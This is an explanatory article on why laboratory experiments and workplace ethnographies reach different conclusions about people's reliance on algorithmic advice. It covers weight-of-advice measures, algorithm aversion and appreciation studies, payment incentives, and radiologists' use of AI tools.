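# Why laboratory measures of reliance and workplace ethnography disagree about algorithm use

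## What are the two kinds of study, and where do they seem to conflict?

Many jobs now involve algorithmic advice, which is a prediction, score, recommendation or draft that software offers to someone who keeps the final decision. Examples include a credit score on a loan officer's screen and a circle that a program draws around a suspicious spot on an X-ray. Researchers have two main ways of studying what people do with this advice. Experimenters give people a controlled task, often online, and measure how much the advice changes their answers. Ethnographers spend months in a workplace and watch what happens to the tool there. Reading only the experiments can leave quite a different impression from reading only the ethnographies.

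Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, showed people online a photograph of a crowd and asked how many people were in it. Participants gave a number, saw a second number that supposedly came from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images", and answered again. On average, they moved towards the algorithm's figure, and they moved further than participants who were told the second number was the average guess of 5,000 people.

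Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, watched radiologists at a large American teaching hospital read mammograms. The radiologist formed an opinion, clicked a button to display the spots an AI tool had marked as malignant, and then wrote the report. The marks usually differed from the radiologist's opinion, and the radiologist usually looked at them briefly and moved on. One radiologist said, "I blow so many things off."

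The participant and the radiologist both make a judgment, look at the advice, and then decide, so the order of these steps can't explain why the participant revises that judgment and the radiologist doesn't. Nearly everything else differs between the two settings, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

### The methods and their vocabulary

The crowd-counting task is a judge-advisor experiment, in which a participant makes an estimate, sees advice and then gives a final estimate. It produces a single number, the weight of advice, which is the percentage of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers. Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 160 and settles on 130 has moved half the distance, a weight of 50%. A weight of 0% means the person ignored the advice, and 100% means they adopted it fully. Because participants are randomly assigned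 to see the word "algorithm" or not, the experimenter can attribute a reliable difference between the groups to that word.

A vignette experiment requires less of its participants, who respond to a hypothetical situation whose details the researcher varies at random. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) cite an early example by Promberger and Baron (2006), in which people imagined themselves as patients and received a recommendation about an operation. Participants followed it more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. Researchers can use this method to study decisions about surgery or prison sentences quickly, but the answers are about what people think they would do.

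Workplace ethnography is long observation of people at work, usually with interviews and documents, to explain what they do and why. Lebovitz and her colleagues spent ten months and more than 500 hours observing three departments with 40 radiologists. They also conducted 33 interviews and collected medical notes, regulatory filings and vendors' papers. Ethnographers do not assign anything at random, so they have a harder time isolating a cause. But they hear the reason a doctor gives for dismissing a mark when the doctor dismisses it, and they are also present on days when the software is down.

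An override is a final decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation, as when a radiologist reports no clot where the software has flagged one. Override rates can be high, and they can change. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that physicians typically override about half the warnings from an older kind of software, rule-based alerts about dangerous drug combinations.

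Whether an override was a mistake depends on the ground truth, the outcome or expert label used to score a judgement as right or wrong. Experimenters usually have it before they begin. In one task, Logg and colleagues asked people to guess someone's weight from a photograph; the advice was 163 pounds and the true weight was 164. By contrast, Lebovitz and colleagues lacked full information on the later health of the mammography department's patients. Because some cancers become apparent only years later, the researchers could not tell whether ignoring the tool had led to better or worse treatment.

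External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for other people, tasks, tools and settings. For example, does a result about counting heads in a photograph hold for a doctor counting nodules in a lung? People usually raise external validity when discussing experiments, but it applies to ethnographies too. Lebovitz and her colleagues studied one well-funded American teaching hospital, which isn't representative of the world's hospitals, and they don't treat it as if it were. They also decline to extend their conclusions to work where errors have minor consequences, such as correcting grammar.

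### Trust and reliance

Reliance is the extent to which a person's decision depends on algorithmic advice. Agreement alone doesn't show reliance, because a person may have followed the advice or reached the same answer alone. If a radiologist spots a clot before the software flags it, for example, the radiologist would have reported it anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, makes this point about measures that count only agreement. A judge-advisor experiment avoids the problem by recording the person's estimate before the advice appears, but workplace records often lack that first opinion.

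In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their words, "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". They connect the two with a model borrowed from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

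Other researchers define trust differently. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, treats trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Others infer "demonstrated trust" from what people do. Lee and See object to such definitions because workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour, and a researcher who infers trust from behaviour will attribute their effects to trust. This matters here because a researcher who treats trust and reliance as the same thing cannot accommodate the ethnographers' explanation for neglected tools. Ethnographers attribute the neglect largely to workload, routine and accountability for mistakes, all of which can keep people from relying on a tool they trust.

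People can also rely on what they distrust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who thought highly of their human teaching assistants but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. The students doubted AI tools but used them anyway. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one said. Eight people's accounts of their own habits can show that this pattern occurs, but not how common it is.

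A much larger survey points in a similar direction. In the *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. Of those who answered a question about trust, only 6.6% said they trusted it for many tasks including important work decisions, while 48% trusted it when they could easily verify the output. These answers are compatible because time spent with a tool is not reliance either. A programmer who checks every line may use AI all day and still make nearly all the decisions themselves.

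### What each side reports

Experimenters and ethnographers have each reported mixed findings about whether people embrace or shun algorithms, so the conflict is not simply that experimenters find the first and ethnographers the second.

Experimenters report both algorithm aversion, which means giving an algorithm less weight than a comparable human source, and algorithm appreciation, which means giving it more. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described people who often preferred an inferior human forecaster to a superior algorithm, while Logg and her colleagues found that lay people leaned towards the algorithm. Pooling the studies has not settled which response is more common. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) summarizes a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw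 no need for personal treatment, and otherwise tended to prefer humans. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on consumers and found a slight average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They call consumer resistance strongly dependent on context and "often an artifact of how researchers study it". Such a small average, across results that vary this much, is a poor guide to how people will respond to any particular tool.

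Ethnographic findings also vary. The mammography department ignored its tool. *Algorithms in practice* (2017), Angèle Christin's comparison of web journalism and criminal justice, documents people who dragged their feet, gamed the numbers or openly criticized the algorithms. But Lebovitz and her colleagues found that chest radiologists looking for lung cancer at the hospital they studied examined the tool's marks and regularly changed their opinions because of them. They also warn of professionals who accept a tool's output without much reflection, although in most of the unreflective cases they describe, the radiologist ignored the output.

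The disagreement is about what one would need to know to predict use, not really about whether people like algorithms. Experimental researchers mostly look at features of the advice and the person receiving it, such as the label, the accuracy, the difficulty of the task, and whether the person has just seen the algorithm err. Ethnographers look at features of the workplace, such as how many minutes a case gets, who answers for an error, and whether anyone can check the output against something else. By the experimenters' criteria, the mammography tool looked promising, since published research put its detection rate close to that of trained radiologists, but the radiologists still disregarded it.

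### Four things "disagree" could mean

The two kinds of study may measure different things. The weight of advice measures how far advice moves a single judgement, whereas an ethnographer wants to know whether the tool changes the work. In the hospital, all the radiologists appeared to "use" their tools, in that they looked at the results, but in two of the three departments the results rarely altered the diagnosis. A count of clicks would show use in all three departments, while a comparison of diagnoses would show little effect in two of them, and both would be accurate. The choice of measure also matters in the laboratory. The meta-analysis that MIT Sloan summarizes found more appreciation of algorithms where researchers recorded attitudes than where they recorded behaviour. If this is the whole explanation, the findings do not contradict each other, and the remaining work is to learn how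 one measure translates into another.

The two kinds of study may disagree because they observe different people with different stakes. A participant in an experiment may be working for entry into a $10 raffle, while a doctor risks missing a cancer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and seven simulated the AI system instead of running a real one. If so, the laboratory method is sound and the problem is recruitment. Experimenters could recruit professionals, give them something to lose, and expect results closer to what ethnographers see. Logg and her colleagues found at least a hint of this, in that people who make forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did.

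The same doctor might also treat the same advice differently in a quiet room than on a shift with more than a hundred patients and under three minutes for each. If so, better recruitment would not help an experiment that leaves out the working conditions responsible for the difference. The three hospital departments offer some support for this explanation. Their radiologists held similar attitudes towards AI, and their tools had similar reported performance and gave no reasons for their output, yet only one department regularly used the advice. That is hard to explain by attitudes alone. It doesn't establish that time pressure was responsible, however, since the departments also differed in the disease, the type of image and the other evidence available.

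**Contradictory claims about the same behaviour.** This is the only one of the four kinds of conflict in which at least one side must be wrong. The experimenter and the ethnographer would have to expect different results from the same sort of people doing the same task with the same tool, under the same conditions and scored in the same way. The studies of crowd-counting and mammography come nowhere near meeting that standard. Finding out whether such a contradiction exists would require a matched pair of studies, one in the laboratory and one at work.

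These explanations can overlap, and the mixture may well vary by tool, but they have different remedies. A manager with a favourable laboratory result should ask for a different measure if the quantities differ, a trial with the actual staff if the people differ, and a trial on an ordinary working day if the setting is what matters. The later sections cover tests of which of the four explanations applies.

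## What do laboratory experiments on algorithmic advice measure, and what do they find?

Some laboratory studies measure how far people shift their estimates towards an algorithm's advice, which is called the weight of advice. Others make people choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. The best-known paper on algorithm aversion has people choose, while the best-known paper on algorithm appreciation mostly measures the weight of advice. This difference partly explains why their findings appear to conflict.

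### A judge-advisor trial, step by step

Logg and colleagues gave 202 people a typical task. Participants looked at a photograph of a person, guessed the person's weight, and rated how likely their guess was to be within 10 pounds of the truth. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds. Some participants read that an algorithm had calculated this figure from other people's estimates, and the rest read that it was the average of other people's estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged 415 guesses. Participants then guessed again and gave a new confidence rating.

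From the two guesses and the advice, the researchers calculate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the first estimate is 40, the advice is 60 and the final estimate is 45. The person has moved 5 of a possible 20, so the weight is 0.25. In the photograph task, the average weight was 0.45 for participants who read about an algorithm and 0.30 for those who read about other people.

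Very different behaviour can produce the same average. A mean of 0.25 might come from everyone moving a quarter of the way toward the advice, or from a quarter of participants adopting it outright while the rest ignored it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products, showed them one of two AI-generated portfolios, and let them revise their choices. About 37% of the difference between the two recommended portfolios carried over into people's final choices. But 19% of participants changed nothing, and those who did revise typically moved about halfway to the portfolio they were shown.

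### Where the measure breaks down

The weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero, but the advice may still have affected the person. Across six experiments, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that advice close to people's own estimates made them more confident, and could do so even when they gave it zero weight. If software confirms a doctor's diagnosis, the doctor might skip a further test, and the weight of advice would not capture that effect.

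The weight is also unstable when the first guess is close to the advice. If someone guesses 59, sees advice of 60 and settles on 62 after another look at the photograph, the weight is 3, or 300%. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes this instability and the possibility of negative values. Someone who starts at 40, sees advice of 60 and moves to 30 has a weight of −0.5.

Many researchers, including Logg and her colleagues, replace ratios below 0 with 0 and ratios above 1 with 1. This keeps a few extreme ratios from dominating the average, but it also gives a person who moved away from the advice the same score as a person who ignored it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, warn that the practice can mask the true size of the effect. They also describe an alternative, which divides the distance a person moved by that distance plus the remaining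 gap to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction. If the advice is 60, moving from 40 to 45 scores 5/(5 + 15), or 0.25, and moving from 40 to 30 scores 10/(10 + 30), which is also 0.25.

The weight also depends on how far the advice is from a person's own opinion. Schultze and his colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice at a middle distance than to advice that was near or far, whereas earlier researchers had concluded that the weight falls steadily with distance. When the advice was near, many people just kept their first answer.

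This complicates comparisons between groups. The same good advice may be close to most experts' first estimates and far from most novices', so the two groups could have different weights even if they thought equally well of the algorithm. Logg and her colleagues checked for an effect of distance in the photograph task and reported that people's first estimates did not correlate with their weights. I would not rely on that check, because estimates above and below the advice can be equally far from it, as 143 and 183 are from 163.

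More basically, the weight does not show whether the person was right to move. If the truth in the first example was 42, the person who went from 40 to 45 moved too far, and if it was 60, they should have adopted the advice in full. Researchers therefore compare weights with a benchmark. Someone who gets advice from one randomly chosen peer will generally do best by averaging the two opinions, which is a weight of 0.5. People usually give advice less weight than that. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, puts the average weight at 0.32 when the description of the advisor suggests low quality, 0.37 when it is neutral and 0.48 when it suggests high quality. The weights of 0.30 and 0.45 in the photograph task are close to the two ends of this range, so people may treat the word "algorithm" mainly as a hint that the advice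 is good.

In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, with 671 participants, people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's, but they underused the algorithm's advice more when measured against the best weights. Some participants learned that their advice came from one random person, and others that it came from an algorithm using 314 people's estimates. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, which is algorithm appreciation. But the researchers put the best weights at 0.5 for the person and 1 for the algorithm, so participants fell short by 0.26 with the person's advice and by 0.66 with the algorithm's.

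Moving too far toward advice can also do harm, even when the advice helps on average. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own first estimate, and overall accuracy improved. But wrong advice also overturned correct assessments, at a rate of about 7%.

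### Betting on a model or on a person

*Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, reports five studies in which people had to bet on a forecaster. The studies had 361, 206, 410, 1,036 and 354 participants and did not measure advice weights.

In the first study, participants played a business school's admissions officer. They used application data, such as test scores and interview ratings, to predict how well real past students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to make 15 practice forecasts and see the outcomes, to see the model's forecasts and the outcomes, to do both, or to skip the practice. Before making ten paid forecasts, everyone chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for all ten.

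The model predicted the students' results more accurately than the participants did. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the actual results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' predictions. In two of the other studies, the task was to rank American states by their number of airline passengers. The correlations were 0.92 for the model and 0.69 for the participants, and the participants' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

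The largest study used the airline task, and *Reproducing the original findings*, an online re-analysis of its data, gives the full counts. Of the 528 people who had not seen the model perform, 302 (57%) bet on it, compared with 217 (43%) of the 508 who had. Seeing their own mistakes made almost no difference to people's choices. Across the five studies, participants who practised alongside the model saw it beat them in 83% of cases. Those who had seen it win were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically reliable in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

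Dietvorst and his colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in algorithms faster than in other people. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a human's results lowered confidence in the human in only one.

Some of that lost confidence was deserved. In the largest study, participants with no practice expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got 6 right. Those who had watched it expected about 15, which was still too high but much closer. It is harder to explain why most of them then bet on themselves, even though on average they expected to get only about 9 states exactly right.

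Participants had to bet on either the model or their own judgement. Someone who would have liked to rely 40% on the model and 60% on their own judgement would probably have counted as rejecting the model. The forced choice also meant that a small change in opinion among people who were nearly indifferent could produce a large change in the percentages. The same researchers later relaxed this rule in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), which reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

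### The same advice under two labels

Logg and her colleagues mostly asked instead whether people give identical advice more weight when they think an algorithm produced it. People did so in the photograph task and in several others. When 215 people predicted the chart positions of pop songs, they gave advice a weight of 0.37 if it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.21 if it was attributed to people. When 286 people predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable one stranger would find another, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. The team also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, and on average they wrongly expected human advice to get the higher weight.

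The team also compared 70 professionals who worked in American national security with 301 people from an online marketplace for small tasks. Both groups guessed how heavy the person in the photograph was and estimated the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online participants gave the algorithm more weight than human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either.

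This made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities someone gives and what happens, and ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The two groups were about equally accurate after advice from people, but the online participants were more accurate than the professionals after advice from an algorithm.

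Three events are a small sample for judging anyone's forecasting. The advice was very good on Tesla but poor on sanctions. It gave them a 12% chance, and they came on 29 December, just before the deadline. The two groups also differed in more than expertise. Professionals do not always discount advice this heavily. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk gave an AI's advice an average weight of 0.54.

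### Why both papers can be right

Logg and her colleagues borrowed the airline task for one of their experiments, which makes a fairly direct comparison possible.

| Study | Decision | Seen the algorithm's results? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, largest study | Bet on own forecast or model's | No | 57% chose the model |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, largest study | Bet on own forecast or model's | Yes | 43% chose the model |
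| Logg and colleagues, airline task | Bet on own forecast or model's | No | 66% chose the model |
| Logg and colleagues, airline task | Bet on another participant's forecast or model's | No | 88% chose the model |
| Logg and colleagues, photograph task | How far to move towards advice | No | Weight of 0.45 for an algorithm, 0.30 for people |

Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people turn away from an algorithm after watching it make mistakes. Logg and her colleagues studied people who had not watched the algorithm perform. In both papers, most people chose to rely on the algorithm before they saw any results. Logg and her colleagues point out that later writers often cite the earlier paper as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, which Dietvorst and his colleagues never claimed to show.

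People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Replacing the participant's own forecast with a stranger's raised the share choosing the model from 66% to 88%. Confidence in the model was nearly the same in the two groups, at 3.72 and 3.80 on a five-point scale, but people were more confident in their own forecasts than in a stranger's. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore people's confidence in their own judgment. That confidence can't explain all of the aversion, because seeing the model's errors still made people less likely to choose it when Dietvorst and his colleagues had them choose between the model and another participant.

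The experiments also differ in how they measure reliance. A participant who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and a person's advice a weight of 0.30 shows algorithm appreciation, but still gives their own estimate more than half the weight. If that participant had to bet on a single forecaster, they might well choose themselves.

The two papers are useful for what they show about causes, such as the effect of seeing errors, but neither is a good guide to how willing people are to use algorithms now. A meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, covering two decades of experiments on consumers, found that average aversion had shrunk almost to nothing in the most recent years. Aversion was also smaller in studies that more closely resembled everyday life.

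### When the person knows something the algorithm does not

In these experiments the participant usually has no information that the algorithm lacks, but people at work often have some. A shop manager, for example, may know about a street festival that is missing from the sales data, and should then depart from the forecast.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested whether people depart from an algorithm's forecasts at the right times. Participants predicted demand for 20 products using the algorithm's predictions, and sometimes had valuable information of their own. They tended towards "naïve advice-weighting", in which they averaged their own prediction with the algorithm's and used the same weight whether or not they had extra information. This raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

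Giving an algorithm's advice a constant weight makes predictions worse when the manager knows more in some weeks than in others. Suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 100 every week. In an ordinary week, the manager has no special knowledge and guesses 80. In the week of a festival, the manager correctly expects 140. If the manager always splits the difference, the final predictions are 90 in the ordinary week, when 100 would have been better, and 120 in the festival week, when 140 would have been right. The weight of advice is 0.5 both times, which looks ideal by the usual benchmark, but the manager relied on the algorithm too little in the ordinary week and too much in the festival week.

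When the researchers showed participants which information the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, prediction error fell by 25%. In a further experiment, error fell by 34% when the researchers steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to adjust the algorithm's figure. In the example, the manager would start from 100 and add 40 for the festival.

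Private information also makes a low weight on the algorithm's advice harder to interpret, because the person may have a low opinion of the algorithm or a high opinion of their own knowledge. Suppose someone combines two independent estimates according to how precise each seems. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* shows that a weight of *w* on the AI's estimate then implies a ratio of *w*/(1 − *w*) between the perceived precision of the AI and that of the person's own starting view. For example, someone who gives the AI a weight of 0.25 sees it as one third as precise as their own view. Underrating the AI and overrating oneself can produce the same ratio, but they would need quite different remedies.

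*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) separated the two explanations in work on fact-checking. People responded too little to confident AI predictions, more because they were overconfident in their own information than because they had too little confidence in the AI. That fits the airline task, in which people's confidence in the model barely changed when the rival forecaster changed.

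The assumption that the two estimates are independent often fails too. A radiologist and software that look at the same scan share most of their evidence, so their agreement should raise confidence less than agreement between two separate tests. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) mathematically model people who combine private information with an AI's recommendation imperfectly. The model includes correlation neglect, the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent. A person who makes this mistake can judge the accuracy of each source correctly and still give the advice too much weight.

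### What experiments do well

Random assignment lets these experiments isolate a cause, such as the label in the photograph task. In a workplace, advice from software and from a colleague usually differs in quality, speed and cost as well as in label.

A good control group also shows what people would have done anyway. The weight of advice counts any movement towards the advice as a response to it, but people sometimes change their minds just because they get a second try. Choi and colleagues dealt with this by randomly assigning the content of the advice. People shown the aggressive portfolio ended up with riskier investments than those shown the conservative one, and second thoughts alone would not produce that difference.

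*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment on charitable donations that included a group with no advisor. Participants preferred the AI's advice to a human's, but the final donations of those who received AI advice were no different from those of people who got human advice or none. Neither kind of advice therefore had a detectable effect on donations. Without the no-advisor group, the results might have suggested that both advisors were equally persuasive.

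Experimenters can also separately vary two things that are normally introduced together. Choi and colleagues gave half of their participants a short explanation with the recommended portfolio, and the explanation made no detectable difference to how much of the advice they followed. A bank that introduced a new model and new explanations on the same day could not have separated their effects using its own records.

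## How much do participants, stakes and payment change the laboratory result?

Laboratory studies and ethnographies may disagree because they observe different people with different stakes. If so, laboratory results should change when experimenters vary the participants, the stakes or the payment.

The pool of participants is usually narrow. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Nearly all used novices, and in 45% of them the task did not match the participants' expertise. These counts can't show whether professionals would behave differently, which would require experiments that compare them with novices.

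### Imagined stakes and real ones

*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 143 German students played a businessperson who had to choose an algorithm or human experts to provide a service. Each student saw one of six services. Three could have grave consequences: driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. The other three were matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather.

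The odds and the money were the same for all six services. Students knew that the algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and the experts 60%, and they earned €4 for a success, so choosing the experts cost them 40 cents on average. They chose the algorithm in 50.7% of the decisions about grave services and 70.8% of the decisions about trivial ones. The researchers had expected the reverse, because they thought people would think harder about grave decisions.

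The seriousness of the decision may not be the whole reason. People are used to computers forecasting the weather, and some may not have believed that a self-driving car beats a human driver. Students also rated the seriousness of choosing recipes at 7.9 out of 10, close to the 8.7 for criminal case files. A cleaner test would vary the seriousness within one service, for example by comparing a routine scan with one for a life-threatening disease. Filiz and his colleagues leave that to later work. They also cite two earlier vignette experiments with conflicting results on whether the consequences matter.

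The serious consequences in this experiment, such as prison or a missed diagnosis, were hypothetical, and the real stake was €4 in every group. The experiment therefore shows that describing serious consequences can change people's choices, but it did not test the effect of real ones. The researchers suspect that raising the payment from €4 to €8 would make little difference, but they did not try it.

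A few other teams have varied the amount of real money at stake. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 papers on decisions that online crowd workers made with AI. It mentions one team that found that rewards affected overreliance, which means following AI advice when one's own judgement would have been better. Another team found that the amount at stake did not affect lay people's trust in a model, at least within the narrow range it tried. Both findings could be right, since trust and reliance are different.

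### How a bonus rule changes the best strategy

Of the 97 papers that Kaur and colleagues reviewed, 52 mention a bonus, but only 12 discuss how payment might have affected the results. The bonus rules vary a good deal. One team paid $5 to anyone whose overall accuracy exceeded 65%. Another paid five cents for each correct prediction and deducted two cents for each wrong one. A third picked one prediction at random and paid $1 if it was correct. Under the first rule, someone comfortably above 65% has little reason to think hard about the next case, whereas under the second, every prediction changes the payment.

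Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out what a rational participant would do. The participant either accepts the AI's answer, which takes no effort, or solves the problem alone, which does. Accepting pays at least as well when:

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − effort cost / (reward + penalty)

Suppose a participant earns 6 pence for a correct answer and loses nothing for a wrong one, and avoiding the effort of solving a problem is worth 1 penny to them. The effort saved is then worth a sixth of the reward, so accepting the AI's answer is the better strategy even if the AI is up to about 17 percentage points less accurate than the participant. Someone who follows advice less accurate than their own judgement may therefore be saving effort, without being gullible or impressed by algorithms.

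The researchers tested two alternatives. The flat bonus pays 3 pence for any correct answer and another 3 pence if the participant solved the problem alone. The targeted bonus also pays 3 pence for any correct answer but adds 6 pence for solving the problem alone only when the AI's confidence is low. The table applies all three rules to two invented problems, keeping the effort cost at 1 penny. In the first problem, the person is right 80% of the time and the AI, which has low confidence, is right 70% of the time. In the second, the person is right 70% of the time and the AI, which has high confidence, is right 95% of the time.

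| Payment rule | Person 80%, AI 70% | Person 70%, AI 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept (4.2p against 3.8p) | Accept (5.7p against 3.2p) |
| Flat bonus | Solve (3.8p against 2.1p) | Solve (3.2p against 2.85p) |
| Targeted bonus | Solve (6.2p against 2.1p) | Accept (2.85p against 1.1p) |

Only the targeted bonus makes it profitable to use the more accurate source in both problems. The standard rule leads to too much reliance in the first problem, and the flat bonus leads to too little in the second.

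In the experiment, 180 people sorted 30 distorted pictures into 16 categories. Participants could earn at most £1.80 under each of the three payment rules. The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved performance, while the flat bonus led participants to pursue the reward at the expense of performance. A researcher who used only one of these rules could easily have mistaken its effect for a general fact about how people treat AI.

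Paying for performance can also increase reliance. Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, had almost 1,500 people estimate prices. Those whose pay depended on their own performance, or on beating others in a tournament, worked longer and relied more on the algorithm than those on fixed pay. Under Holstein and his colleagues' formula, a participant on fixed pay gains nothing by working and should accept every answer, so the formula does not predict this result. This is possibly because the easiest option varies between tasks. Accepting a label saves the work of finding one, but someone who has already made an estimate saves effort by not changing it.

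Older experiments had suggested the opposite. Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, in *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an earlier summary of the same experiment, cite studies from 1986 and 1990 in which financial incentives undermined the benefits of an algorithm, apparently because people put unproductive effort into their own judgements instead.

Payment can also change how much a label matters. In Greiner and his colleagues' experiment, people used the advice more when they read that the algorithm also incorporated human expertise, especially if they received fixed pay. Experimenters who pay a flat fee may therefore find larger label effects than those who pay for accuracy.

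### A familiar decision with a payoff

In the pension experiment by Choi and colleagues, employees could revise their investment choices after seeing an AI's recommendation. The experiment avoids some of the complaints about laboratory work because its participants, aged 35 to 55, already had to choose investments and bear the risk in their workplace pension plans.

A computer set the bonus by simulating how the chosen portfolio would perform until the participant turned 60. The simulated wealth determined a payment of 500 to 30,000 won (up to roughly $20). Riskier portfolios made the bonus less predictable, so participants had reason to care about both return and risk.

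Of the participants who revised their portfolios, 95% moved towards the recommendation. The average weight of advice was 0.41 across all participants, including those who changed nothing. The more aggressive of the two recommended portfolios had an expected annual return 3.1 percentage points higher than the other, and participants who saw it ended up with expected returns 1.2 points higher than those who saw the other.

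Choi and colleagues found an overall weight on advice of 0.41, close to the 0.45 that Logg and her colleagues found when people guessed a stranger's body weight from a photograph. This loosely suggests that a familiar decision and a meaningful bonus do not greatly change how people use advice, but the comparison is weak because the two tasks differ in almost every other way. Choi and colleagues also had no comparison group of students or of people on fixed pay, so their results cannot show what effect the participants or the payment had.

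Overconfidence may explain some of the resistance. When asked after their decision, 27% of participants said that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but only 3% had held such a portfolio. Those who wrongly believed this moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. Some may have given this answer to justify a choice they had already made.

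### What changes when professionals take part

Experienced forecasters in Logg and her colleagues' study gave little weight to advice of any kind, but physicians in a larger experiment gave a lot of weight to advice from an AI. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes how 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-ray cases with advice from a simulated AI. The advice came with one of two explanations, either a box around the suspicious area or similar images from earlier cases.

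When the advice was correct, the physicians' average accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. The wrong advice may have come with harder cases, so working out how many of the errors the AI caused would require figures for the same cases read without advice. Still, these physicians do not seem to dismiss software.

The radiologists whom Lebovitz and her colleagues watched reading mammograms usually did dismiss the algorithmic advice, so profession alone cannot explain how physicians respond to it. Part of the explanation may be that the physicians in the experiment saw the advice together with the X-ray, whereas the hospital's radiologists formed an opinion before they displayed the tool's marks.

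Experience also varies within a profession. Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, studied 154 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company. The company had built a tool that searched about 7,000 sets of instructions, recommended matches for an employee's help request, and carried out the set the support worker selected. Its top recommendation was right about 90% of the time, but the workers did not know this. In supervised four-hour sessions, each worker typically received four problems to solve by hand and near-identical versions of them to solve with the tool.

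On average, the tool made no detectable difference to the share of problems solved, but its effect varied with experience. Workers with moderate experience did better with it, the least experienced did worse, and the most experienced did about the same. Both the newest and the most senior workers often passed over correct recommendations and sent the problem back for someone to solve by hand.

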